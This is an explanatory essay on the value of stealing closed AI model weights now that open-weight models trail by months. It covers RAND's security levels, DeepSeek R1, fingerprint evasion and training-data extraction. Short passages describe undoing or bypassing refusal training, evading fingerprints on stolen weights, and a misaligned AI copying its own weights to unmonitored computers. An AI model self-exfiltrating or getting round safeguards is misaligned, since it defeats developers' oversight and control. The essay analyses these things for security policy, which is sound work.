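# Near-frontier open-weight models and the value of stealing closed ones

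## Open weights, closed weights and what a thief takes

A large AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through long and expensive training. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and sells use of the model through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

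For several years, security researchers have urged closed developers to guard their weights about as carefully as governments guard secrets, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. But open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a few months, so people who study AI policy disagree about how much a thief would still gain by stealing a closed model and whether that level of security is worth the cost.

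### What weights are, and what it takes to use them

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a reply, the computer turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by the weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, the developer runs this process over enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the output. What the model has learned is stored only in the weights. The program that does the multiplying is comparatively short, and two computers with the same program and weights have the same model, so someone who copies the weights file gets the model's abilities.

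Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives an idea of the scale. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (爱范儿, 2026) puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes, in 96 files. That fits on one consumer hard drive, and copying it over a one-gigabit connection would take about three and a half hours. The technology writer 快刀青衣 explains in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026) that a programmer who opens the files with the right tools finds only layers of number tables, not source code. The holder can train the model further or compress it, but cannot read it line by line.

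The usual case for treating weights as the main prize comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The computing power, training data and improvements in method that make a model costly to develop all go into its weights. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that spending and needs only two more things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the plan of how the layers fit together. RAND put the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens. It thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and could perhaps be worked out from them.

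Running one of today's largest models is not quite trivial, even at half a cent per thousand tokens. Kimi K3 consists of 896 sub-networks, or "experts", and uses 16 of them for any one token, so each token passes through about 104 billion weights instead of 2.8 trillion. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use a different 16. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. 快刀青衣 prices these at more than 17 million yuan, well over $2 million, and puts their power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts.

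People also run these models on less hardware. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, ran Kimi K3 on 32 of NVIDIA's H100 processors at $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. At the bottom of the range, *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist's home server that produces 3.11 tokens a second. At that speed, a thousand-word answer takes about seven minutes, and a task that needs 100,000 tokens of output takes about nine hours. The need for chips would therefore limit how many copies of a stolen model a state, a company or a well-funded criminal group could run at once, and how fast, but it would not prevent them from using the model.

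Running a stolen model also takes skill. A user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes setting the model up on sixteen chips in two machines. Of the two common serving programs, SGLang worked, but vLLM failed on a memory fault while loading the weights, even though the architecture was published and official instructions were available. For Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced support on its own chips through both programs, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Someone who steals a closed model gets no such support, and has to steal or reconstruct the architecture too, then adapt the serving software without asking for help in public. A good engineering team could probably do it, but a lone hacker might well end up with a terabyte of weights they can't run.

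### Open weights are not open source

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires more than downloadable weights, though news reports often describe any downloadable model as open source. The developer must also supply the code that prepared the data and trained the model, all the training data that the law allows it to share, and a detailed description of the rest. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute AI2, met it. They found that Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although anyone could download them.

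Few prominent models come close to meeting the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes the required data recipe. Kimi K3 is typical. The chip maker NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists the size, collection method and labelling of Moonshot's training data as undisclosed. Moonshot's licence also sets extra conditions for outside services above a certain revenue or number of users.

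The distinction matters for theft because someone who downloads an open-weight model gets much the same kind of thing as someone who steals a closed one. Both have the trained weights but not the training recipe, so they can run and modify the model but couldn't recreate it from scratch. A fully open-source project gives away more than a thief would get by stealing weights.

### What the holder of a copy can do

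A closed developer can guard against harmful use by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs with classifiers, monitoring accounts and banning some of them, and, if things go badly, withdrawing the model altogether. All of these except refusal training depend on the developer's control of access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that the developer permanently loses those safeguards once the weights are out. Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after they asked again a few times.

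A developer can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of a model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. Training the missing skill back in presumably takes more work than removing a refusal, but anyone who holds the weights can try it without being monitored.

The table compares the three kinds of access. Fine-tuning means further training on new examples, usually to make a model better at one kind of task or to change its behavior.

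| | Guarded service | Downloaded open-weight model | Stolen closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The best that the developer has released | Some months behind the best closed models | The best that the thief can reach, perhaps an unreleased model |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters, account bans | Refusal training, which the holder can often undo | The same as for a download |
| Monitoring | The developer can watch requests and replies | None by the developer | None by the developer |
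| Fine-tuning | As far as the developer allows | Unrestricted | Unrestricted, once the thief has the architecture |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes | No | No |

A downloaded model and a stolen one differ mainly in ability. Someone who wants a model without monitoring, or one that no company can switch off, can download an open-weight one today without stealing anything. Many people want this for good reasons. AISI's list of the benefits of open weights includes private hosting, in which no data goes back to the developer, and the assurance that no provider can change or retire the model.

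How much theft adds therefore depends largely on the first row of the table. The leading closed models on public release in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models, as Franzen (2026) expected in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* when Moonshot announced it in October.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

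Most discussion of how well a developer protects its weights uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and with their help listed 38 ways an attacker might gain access to a model's weights. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. For each class it defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop such attacks.

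| Class | Rough size of the operation | Example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker who works alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A disgruntled employee | SL3 |
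| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading cyber power ranks highest | SL5 |

An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate. RAND puts them in the same class because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defenses needed only partly overlap.

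Each level includes everything in the levels below it. At SL2, the company keeps the weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and follows ordinary good security practice. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, and employees can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, some of the protection moves into hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system. Large files help the defender here, because at one megabit a second, a model the size of Kimi K3 would take nearly five months to copy out. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and seriously obstructed legitimate work.

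At SL5, except when the model is in production use, its weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers of security, under protection equivalent to the American rules for top-secret intelligence. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most attackers in its class. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet possible, and thought that a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

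RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale, so its upper half is less certain than the neat steps suggest. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale also covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since extended it to the know-how behind the models, which is harder to contain because an employee can give it away in conversation.

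By RAND's count, the weights of a leading model had already escaped for good at least once, and perhaps twice. RAND pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral language model in January 2024.

RAND's levels describe roughly what a developer must do to keep out a given class of attacker, but RAND did not say which level any particular model needs. Each step up costs more money and slows the staff down further. Whether a step is worth taking depends on what the attackers it keeps out would gain by getting in. RAND left models that are already public out of its report, since there is no value in securing one copy of a file that anyone can download. It is harder to judge what a thief would gain from a closed model when a rival that anyone can download does nearly everything it does.

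## DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and the dispute over guarding frontier weights

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that did about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, the leading model OpenAI sold at the time. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, and told users they could "distill & commercialize freely". DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens on its own service, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat.

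In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent "reasoning" model, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI published neither the training method nor the full chains of thought, and many observers assumed that foreign competitors were years behind. But Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, pointed out that DeepSeek publicly matched o1 before Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta did.

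*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also explained how DeepSeek had done so. The company started from V3, a general model it had released a month earlier, and trained it on problems whose answers a program could check. The model produced 16 answers to each problem. The training software scored each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusted the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring a second reward for correct formatting.

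This stage used no human-written examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further training made the output more readable and more useful for everyday requests, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. But Guo and colleagues reported that R1 couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and was not much better than V3 at software engineering.

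### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the excitement was about cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips for the final training of V3, not R1. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure excludes earlier research, trial runs, staff and the purchase of the chips.

R1's own training cost was still unknown when Ball wrote. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that 512 chips ran for about 198 hours and later for about 80 hours, and that other work took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or just under $300,000 at the same rental rate. So turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model was very cheap for a company that already had a good one.

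In his January 29 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the relevant generation, worth about $1 billion. He concluded that the company's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies.

V3 was still an efficient model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, about eleven times as many as V3, on better chips, and performed no better. But efficiency had been improving quickly everywhere. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* estimated that a final training run for a GPT-4-level model should have cost around $3 million by then. Amodei said costs usually fell about fourfold a year and called V3 "on-trend at best", close to American models seven to ten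 months older. He runs a competitor and had reason to play DeepSeek down, but outside estimates support his view. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard training-cost formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

Investors took the news badly. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, a loss of $589 billion in market value according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, and rose 8.8% the next day. A common explanation for the fall was that cheaper training would reduce chip sales. Many people who followed AI closely thought this was backwards, since companies could use the savings to train bigger models. Either way, the fall is evidence of what investors expected of chip sales, but it is little evidence of whether weights were still worth stealing.

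### Guard less, or guard more?

However, if DeepSeek could rebuild o1 as R1 for a few million dollars, there seemed to be little reason to spend heavily to stop someone from copying o1. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, set out and answered this argument in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. He replied that the true cost was much higher than a few million dollars, and that GPT-4.5 had certainly cost more and would be more capable once OpenAI had trained it to reason. He thought some weights would always be worth protecting, even if others were not.

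Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a stronger-sounding statement about the controls that keep reasoning samples from leaking out of a company's website. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 samples, many of them R1's written-out reasoning, to turn ordinary open-weight models into reasoning models. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, which made this kind of copying harder. In his newsletter issue *DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed*, Clark (2025) wrote that with R1 freely available, "all these forms of control have become moot". He didn't say that a company could stop guarding its weights, and his argument doesn't support doing so.

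The security engineer Alec Muffett argues that guarding weights is pointless, though he does not base his argument on R1. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, a response to RAND's report, cites earlier failures to keep control of the Unix source code, cryptography and copyrighted music. Those cases differ importantly from closed weights because many people lawfully held copies of the code or the music, and any of them could pass one on. A closed model's weights stay in a few data centres, and Brundage notes that hardly anyone needs direct access to them, even among the company's own researchers.

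Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also seemed to make a concession. Asked about releasing model weights in a Reddit question-and-answer session on January 31, he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025). He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the matter was not a top priority. A company can also publish some models while still guarding a better one. More relevant to theft, he said in another answer that day that he expected OpenAI to keep "less of a lead" than in earlier years, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). A smaller lead leaves less for a thief to gain.

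Amodei's essay argued for tighter limits on chip exports to China and didn't discuss protecting weights. He discussed that a few days later in an interview with Jordan Schneider (2025), *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He said that if a model is very powerful, he doesn't want China to get it by theft or by open release, and if it isn't, neither is a worry. He thought the United States could hope for a lead of two years at most. He expected it to be hard to keep foreign states from stealing the best models for that long, but perhaps possible with help from American counterintelligence and from AI models that are good at cyberdefence. He also said that a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would find it much harder to build the next model from it.

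People who wanted more security disagreed about whether to protect algorithms as well as weights. Brundage would leave most algorithms unprotected, because an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. OpenAI tried to protect both. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) cites a July 2025 Financial Times report that the company had limited which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also kept internal systems offline by default to protect weights. A person close to its security team told the Financial Times that the DeepSeek episode had made the company "much more rigorous" (quoted by OODAloop). OpenAI said that it was not reacting to any particular breach.

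### A match for a model already on sale

R1 is weak evidence about the theft of an unmatched model, because anyone could already pay to use o1. OpenAI had also announced a stronger successor, o3, but had not yet released it. A thief who got into OpenAI's systems in January 2025 would presumably have tried to steal o3, and R1 was no substitute for it.

R1's release does show how quickly a stolen copy of o1 would have lost its value. Someone who took the weights on the day of the preview would have had about four months before a rough equivalent became freely available. Whether four months matter depends on what the model can do. Ball thought that neither o1 nor R1 could support truly dangerous uses such as large autonomous cyberattacks, and Amodei said much the same about the models of the day. The stakes were therefore low, so R1 isn't evidence that a four-month lead with a much more dangerous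 model would be harmless.

The sceptics have a point about companies like DeepSeek. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* judged it unlikely that DeepSeek had stolen any weights, though it could not rule this out. With good engineers and tens of thousands of chips, the company apparently didn't need to. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but securing the weights would not have prevented that.

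R1 made o1 less worth stealing, but it probably made the best unreleased base models more worth stealing. Clark called it fairly easy to make a powerful reasoning model "if you have a good model to start with". DeepSeek had published its method, so a thief who stole a stronger base model could now try to add reasoning to it, as R1's second stage did, for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The cost trend doesn't settle the dispute in favor of more security either. If costs fall fourfold a year, matching a $100 million model takes $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two, so a thief saves much less by stealing it. Amodei would reply that companies put their savings into larger models, which leaves a new and better one to steal each time. That is a reason to guard the newest models closely, but it gives little reason to keep guarding a model after a free one has caught up with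 it.

The case for keeping algorithms secret looks even weaker. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, wrote in a post reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek* that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. If so, stricter secrecy at OpenAI would not have stopped R1. Secrecy might still delay a rival with weaker researchers, or protect ideas that are harder to rediscover than these were.

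### Later verdicts on R1

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between R1's release and that of the first publicly sold closed model to score at least as high on a general index. The gap was 130 days, which dates the closed model to September 12, 2024, the day o1-preview was released. DeepSeek had claimed that R1 equaled the improved version of o1 released in December, but on this index it had apparently only matched the preview. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at that level earlier, so R1 was at least 130 days behind the models a thief might have stolen.

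Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) used a different set of tests in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* and found that R1 was initially 12.1 points behind. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview. Clark estimated that spring that DeepSeek was six to eight months behind the American companies, according to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*.

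Cloutier and colleagues also say that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work. The claim is surely too sweeping, and they give no usage figures, but it fits the weaknesses DeepSeek had admitted. Amodei said at the time that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. A thief who wanted a model for that kind of work would have gained more from stealing a closed one than the mathematics scores alone would lead one to expect.

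Amodei's forecast has not held up well. He expected several companies to be able to make good reasoning models only for a short while, until the leaders spent far more on this kind of training. Yet when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November 2026, it was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure, about half of R1's lag. Cloutier and colleagues, who dismiss R1 as a working tool, think Kimi K3 and another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and other tasks customers pay Anthropic for.

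## The view that stolen weights now add little

R1 prompted the argument that closed weights are hardly worth guarding, and that argument has become stronger as open-weight models have improved. It runs roughly as follows. Anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best closed one. Open-weight models keep improving while a stolen copy doesn't, so they match it within months. A thief can't make much money by selling the copy, because the owner can serve the same model more cheaply and can recognise the copy. The weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it, so they don't help much with building the next one. A government or company that steals a model also risks exposure and retaliation. If all this is right, a thief gains little, and the money needed for extreme security is better spent on something else.

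Dave Banerjee makes several of these points in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, although he wrote the post as a quick list of reasons to steal a model and thinks some of them are good. Parts of the argument depend on things researchers can measure: how close the free models come, how fast they catch up, what it costs to run a model and what an expert can recover from its weights. Other parts depend on judgements about how much a government fears exposure and how much harm someone could do with a few months' lead.

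### A free model that is nearly as good

The argument from free substitutes is that stealing a closed model gains the thief only its extra ability over open-weight models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can adapt it to a particular task and pays only for computing power, as AISI points out. A thief must also pay for the break-in, which on RAND's scale could cost a foreign intelligence agency up to $10 million.

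The thief could also buy much of that extra ability by paying for an account, which can be used for any task the closed developer allows. A stolen copy is therefore most useful for tasks that the free models can't do well enough and that the developer's safeguards block or the user must hide from the developer. The argument holds only if there are few such tasks. Researchers can test this, but only one kind of task at a time, because two models with similar average scores may differ a great deal at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software.

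Muffett's history of the Unix operating system illustrates how a substitute can destroy the value of a secret. AT&T gave universities the source code under strict legal conditions, but they largely ignored them, and people with access to a copy gained influence from it. By Muffett's account, this lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free system, became a credible replacement. The Unix code had been leaking for years by then, but the free replacement made it a commodity. He concludes that a company should publish as much as it can and stay ahead by innovating faster than everyone else.

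Unix users waited about twenty years for a credible free replacement, whereas open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months. But Muffett is writing about commercial advantage. When a free model catches up with a dangerous closed one, the thief loses an advantage because everyone else can now use a model that is just as dangerous.

A stolen copy also becomes less attractive to run. Soon after frontier models gain an ability, models that fit on a consumer graphics chip can match it, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. So a thief may need a rack of expensive chips for an ability that hobbyists will soon have at home. Any weeks the thief spends getting the model to work also shorten the lead over those hobbyists.

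The thief would have to keep stealing to stay at the front. Banerjee suggests this might be hard, because a developer that discovered a theft would tighten its security, and the thief might get only one chance. But he also says he wouldn't be surprised if there were many chances, because security is difficult.

### Selling a stolen model

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by offering a stolen model to the public. He argues that a country like Russia lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. He allows an exception for an unreleased model that would be the best value on the market. Even then, he expects the owner to release it and undercut the thief, though he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy might slow this down.

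He is probably right about running costs, but a thief needs to beat the owner's prices, not its costs. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1's output as DeepSeek charged for R1's, which suggests that prices can be far above the cost of running a model. A thief who had paid nothing for training could undercut the owner and still make a profit, until the owner cut its price. Companies that host open-weight models are a bigger obstacle, because they paid nothing for training either and their customers can avoid buying stolen goods.

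The thief might do better selling to people the owner has banned, who can't buy from the owner at its low prices. But these customers could also use a free model, so the thief could charge them only for the stolen model's extra ability. Banerjee also considers a sale to another government, which he guesses might pay $100 million or more. He thinks only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy, and that the price would fall if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

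The claim that the owner can recognise its model is weaker. Banerjee describes a method in which the developer trains the model to give an unusual response to a secret passphrase, then tries the passphrase on any service it suspects. Researchers call this passphrase and response a fingerprint. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that has the weights and wants to hide where they came from. The host defeated every check under eight of the schemes, 94% of checks under another and 65% under the last, and its model remained useful to ordinary customers.

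*iSeal* (2025) reports that its newer scheme withstands attacks by a thief who controls both the weights and the replies. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, also regard forensic watermarks for stolen weights as effective and cheap. But *DistDNA* (2026) warns that similar answers can't establish that someone copied weights, and that a test may name the wrong model if the real source isn't among the candidates. To prove copying, an accuser would need documents or evidence from the weights themselves.

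Owners and outsiders have recognised some copied models. Nasery and colleagues mention Llama3-V, a 2024 model that its makers withdrew after public testing showed it was derived from another team's model without credit. They also mention the Mistral leak that RAND counted, in which an anonymous user posted a model the company had shared privately with early customers. A more careful thief might well escape notice. Owners can also test only the services they can reach, so recognition doesn't help against a thief who uses the model privately or sells a copy to one government.

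Reselling stolen weights looks unprofitable mainly because free models compete with them, and much less because of fingerprints. This gives a criminal business a reason not to steal weights, but it hardly matters to a thief who wants to use the model.

### What weights reveal about training

Banerjee writes that a thief can learn a model's architecture from stolen weights, but not much else. Even working out the architecture may take effort. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant explains that a weights file at least lists the tables of numbers and their sizes, often with helpful names. A thief could try the standard components one after another. Another participant guesses that the remaining work could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design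 contains. The same participant recalls that Google's Gemma took a fair amount of effort to get working, even with a paper and a faulty program to start from.

But several people in the discussion think a thief who could copy the weights could probably copy some of the code too, and Banerjee says much the same about a developer's algorithmic secrets. So the premise may be true of the weights alone but misleading about a real break-in.

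Anyone can study open-weight models, so they can be used to test how much can be learned from weights alone. OpenAI describes the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. If the data and training recipe could be recovered from the weights, people who want to reproduce the leading open-weight models would presumably have done so by now.

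Researchers have recovered some information about the later stages of training from model weights. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward to find the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the model. They then searched Wikipedia for passages that, taken together, would push the original weights the same way, and had the fine-tuned model label them. A model trained on 1,000 of these passages sorted news stories into four topics with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. With fourteen topics, the method reached 60%, compared with 88% for the real data.

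*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison to estimate how much of each kind of text went into fine-tuning. Its estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on average for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, both small, old models. Guessing equal shares would have been off by 15. Both methods require the original model as well as the finished one, and a thief may get only the finished one.

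In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) extracted training data using only the finished model. A chat program wraps each message in special markers, which developers usually introduce late in training. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model generates the user's message as well, and the result is often very close to a real training example. The researchers tested this on OLMo 2 because its training data is public, so they could check the matches.

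They then trained a base model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original set. The first model did slightly better on school mathematics problems (78% against 74%), worse on harder mathematics (17% against 21%) and much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%). In a second experiment, they extracted 57,000 problems from a model that had learned to reason by trial and error. A new model trained on those problems did about as well on four mathematics tests as the model they were extracted from.

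This is an exception to the premise. Developers put a lot of work into such data, and a thief could try this method where a paying user can't, because a closed service normally doesn't let customers control the markers. But these were small models, and the fine-tuning examples are a tiny part of their training data. OLMo 2's pretraining text alone takes up 22.4 terabytes. The method also doesn't reveal how the developer ran pretraining or which experiments failed. The claim that stolen weights add little still seems right for pretraining, but too strong for the training that follows.

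Banerjee makes another exception for models trained on their developers' internal documents, because a thief could extract secrets by prompting the model. A reader of his post doubted this, because today's models don't reveal how their developers trained them, and the information probably isn't in the training data.

A model can reveal unpublished text it was trained on. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a 14,000-token document about the character Anthropic wanted it to have, and ten further attempts gave almost exactly the same text. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained the model on it. Anthropic published the full document the next month, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). Weiss needed only ordinary access to the model,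 and the document was about values rather than algorithms. But a developer that trained an internal model on its research code would risk exposing much more valuable text in the same way.

### Exposure and the price of security

Banerjee thinks that a government would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, because revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they accused of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies would presumably respond more strongly to the theft of weights.

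Still, the claim that fear of exposure deters theft is probably the weakest part of the case. Brundage recalls that Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office, so the risk of exposure doesn't always deter a state. He also points out that the public might never learn of a break-in at an AI company. Fear of exposure gives a thief more reason to avoid publishing or selling a stolen model than to avoid using it quietly.

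The sceptics' case also depends on how much of a burden protection is. Brundage thinks the main burden is slower research, more than spending on staff or equipment. Limiting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and limiting what staff may know leaves fewer people working on each problem. Annoyed researchers may leave for a competitor. He says a company couldn't accept a measure that slowed its research by half, though most measures would slow it far less. American companies also couldn't require security clearances for everyone, because they depend on too many people who aren't citizens.

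Most of the cost of protecting closed weights is still to come. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below SL3, which is enough to stop criminals but not states. The reviews behind that report warn of catastrophic misuse if someone steals the companies' best models, so they favour spending more. A sceptic would answer that now, before the companies take the most expensive steps, is the time to ask whether those steps are worth taking.

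Brundage disagrees with the sceptics. He half-jokingly calls people "security doomers" if they think that AI companies can't keep out sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He thinks governments and companies could share the cost of developing tools to protect the most important weights, with the aim of making a model much more expensive to steal than to recreate. A sceptic could reply that if a free download recreates most of what a model is good for, even moderate security makes theft the more expensive option. But this argument applies only to models that have a close free equivalent.

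### Banerjee's other reasons to steal

The argument from free substitutes weakens some of the reasons on Banerjee's list more than others. He expects that a thief could train away a model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Sceptics answer that anyone can do this with a downloaded model, so only the stolen model's extra ability counts. Banerjee also imagines activists stealing a model to publish it, but he thinks this very unlikely unless AI makes attacking much easier than defending, in which case he would worry more about states.

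The list also includes theft by the model itself. An AI system whose goals conflict with its developer's (a misaligned system) might copy its own weights to computers that nobody monitors. Freely available models don't reduce this risk, because the danger is that this particular system would be running outside its developer's control.

Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if the model speeds up AI research. He imagines a future GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes research five times as fast. A country that stole it could use it to build successors and overtake the leaders, even as the stolen copy aged. There might also be no free model close to it. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model without that effect on research may not be so valuable to steal.

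## The view that stolen weights still add a great deal

Sceptics usually compare an open-weight model with a closed one that anyone can already pay to use. People who want much stronger security think this comparison leaves out most of what a thief would want. A thief may want to use the model in the months before an open-weight one catches up, or for a dangerous task that open-weight models still do badly. The thief may also take a model that the public can't use at all.

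Some who hold this view put the gain very high. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on weights, told his interviewer that a thief might gain "years of advantage". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also warns that a theft could erase years of technological lead. These estimates are hard to reconcile with open-weight models that trail closed ones by months, but the case for guarding weights rests on several narrower claims that don't require so large a gain. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

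### Months in which to repair software

When a closed model becomes much better at hacking, defenders with access to it have time to find and fix weak points before attackers get anything as good. AISI calls this preparation time and gives it as one reason to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Stealing the closed model shortens that time.

A few months matter more when an ability arrives suddenly. AISI says that two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance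 warned in June that AI was months from dramatically speeding up cyberattacks.

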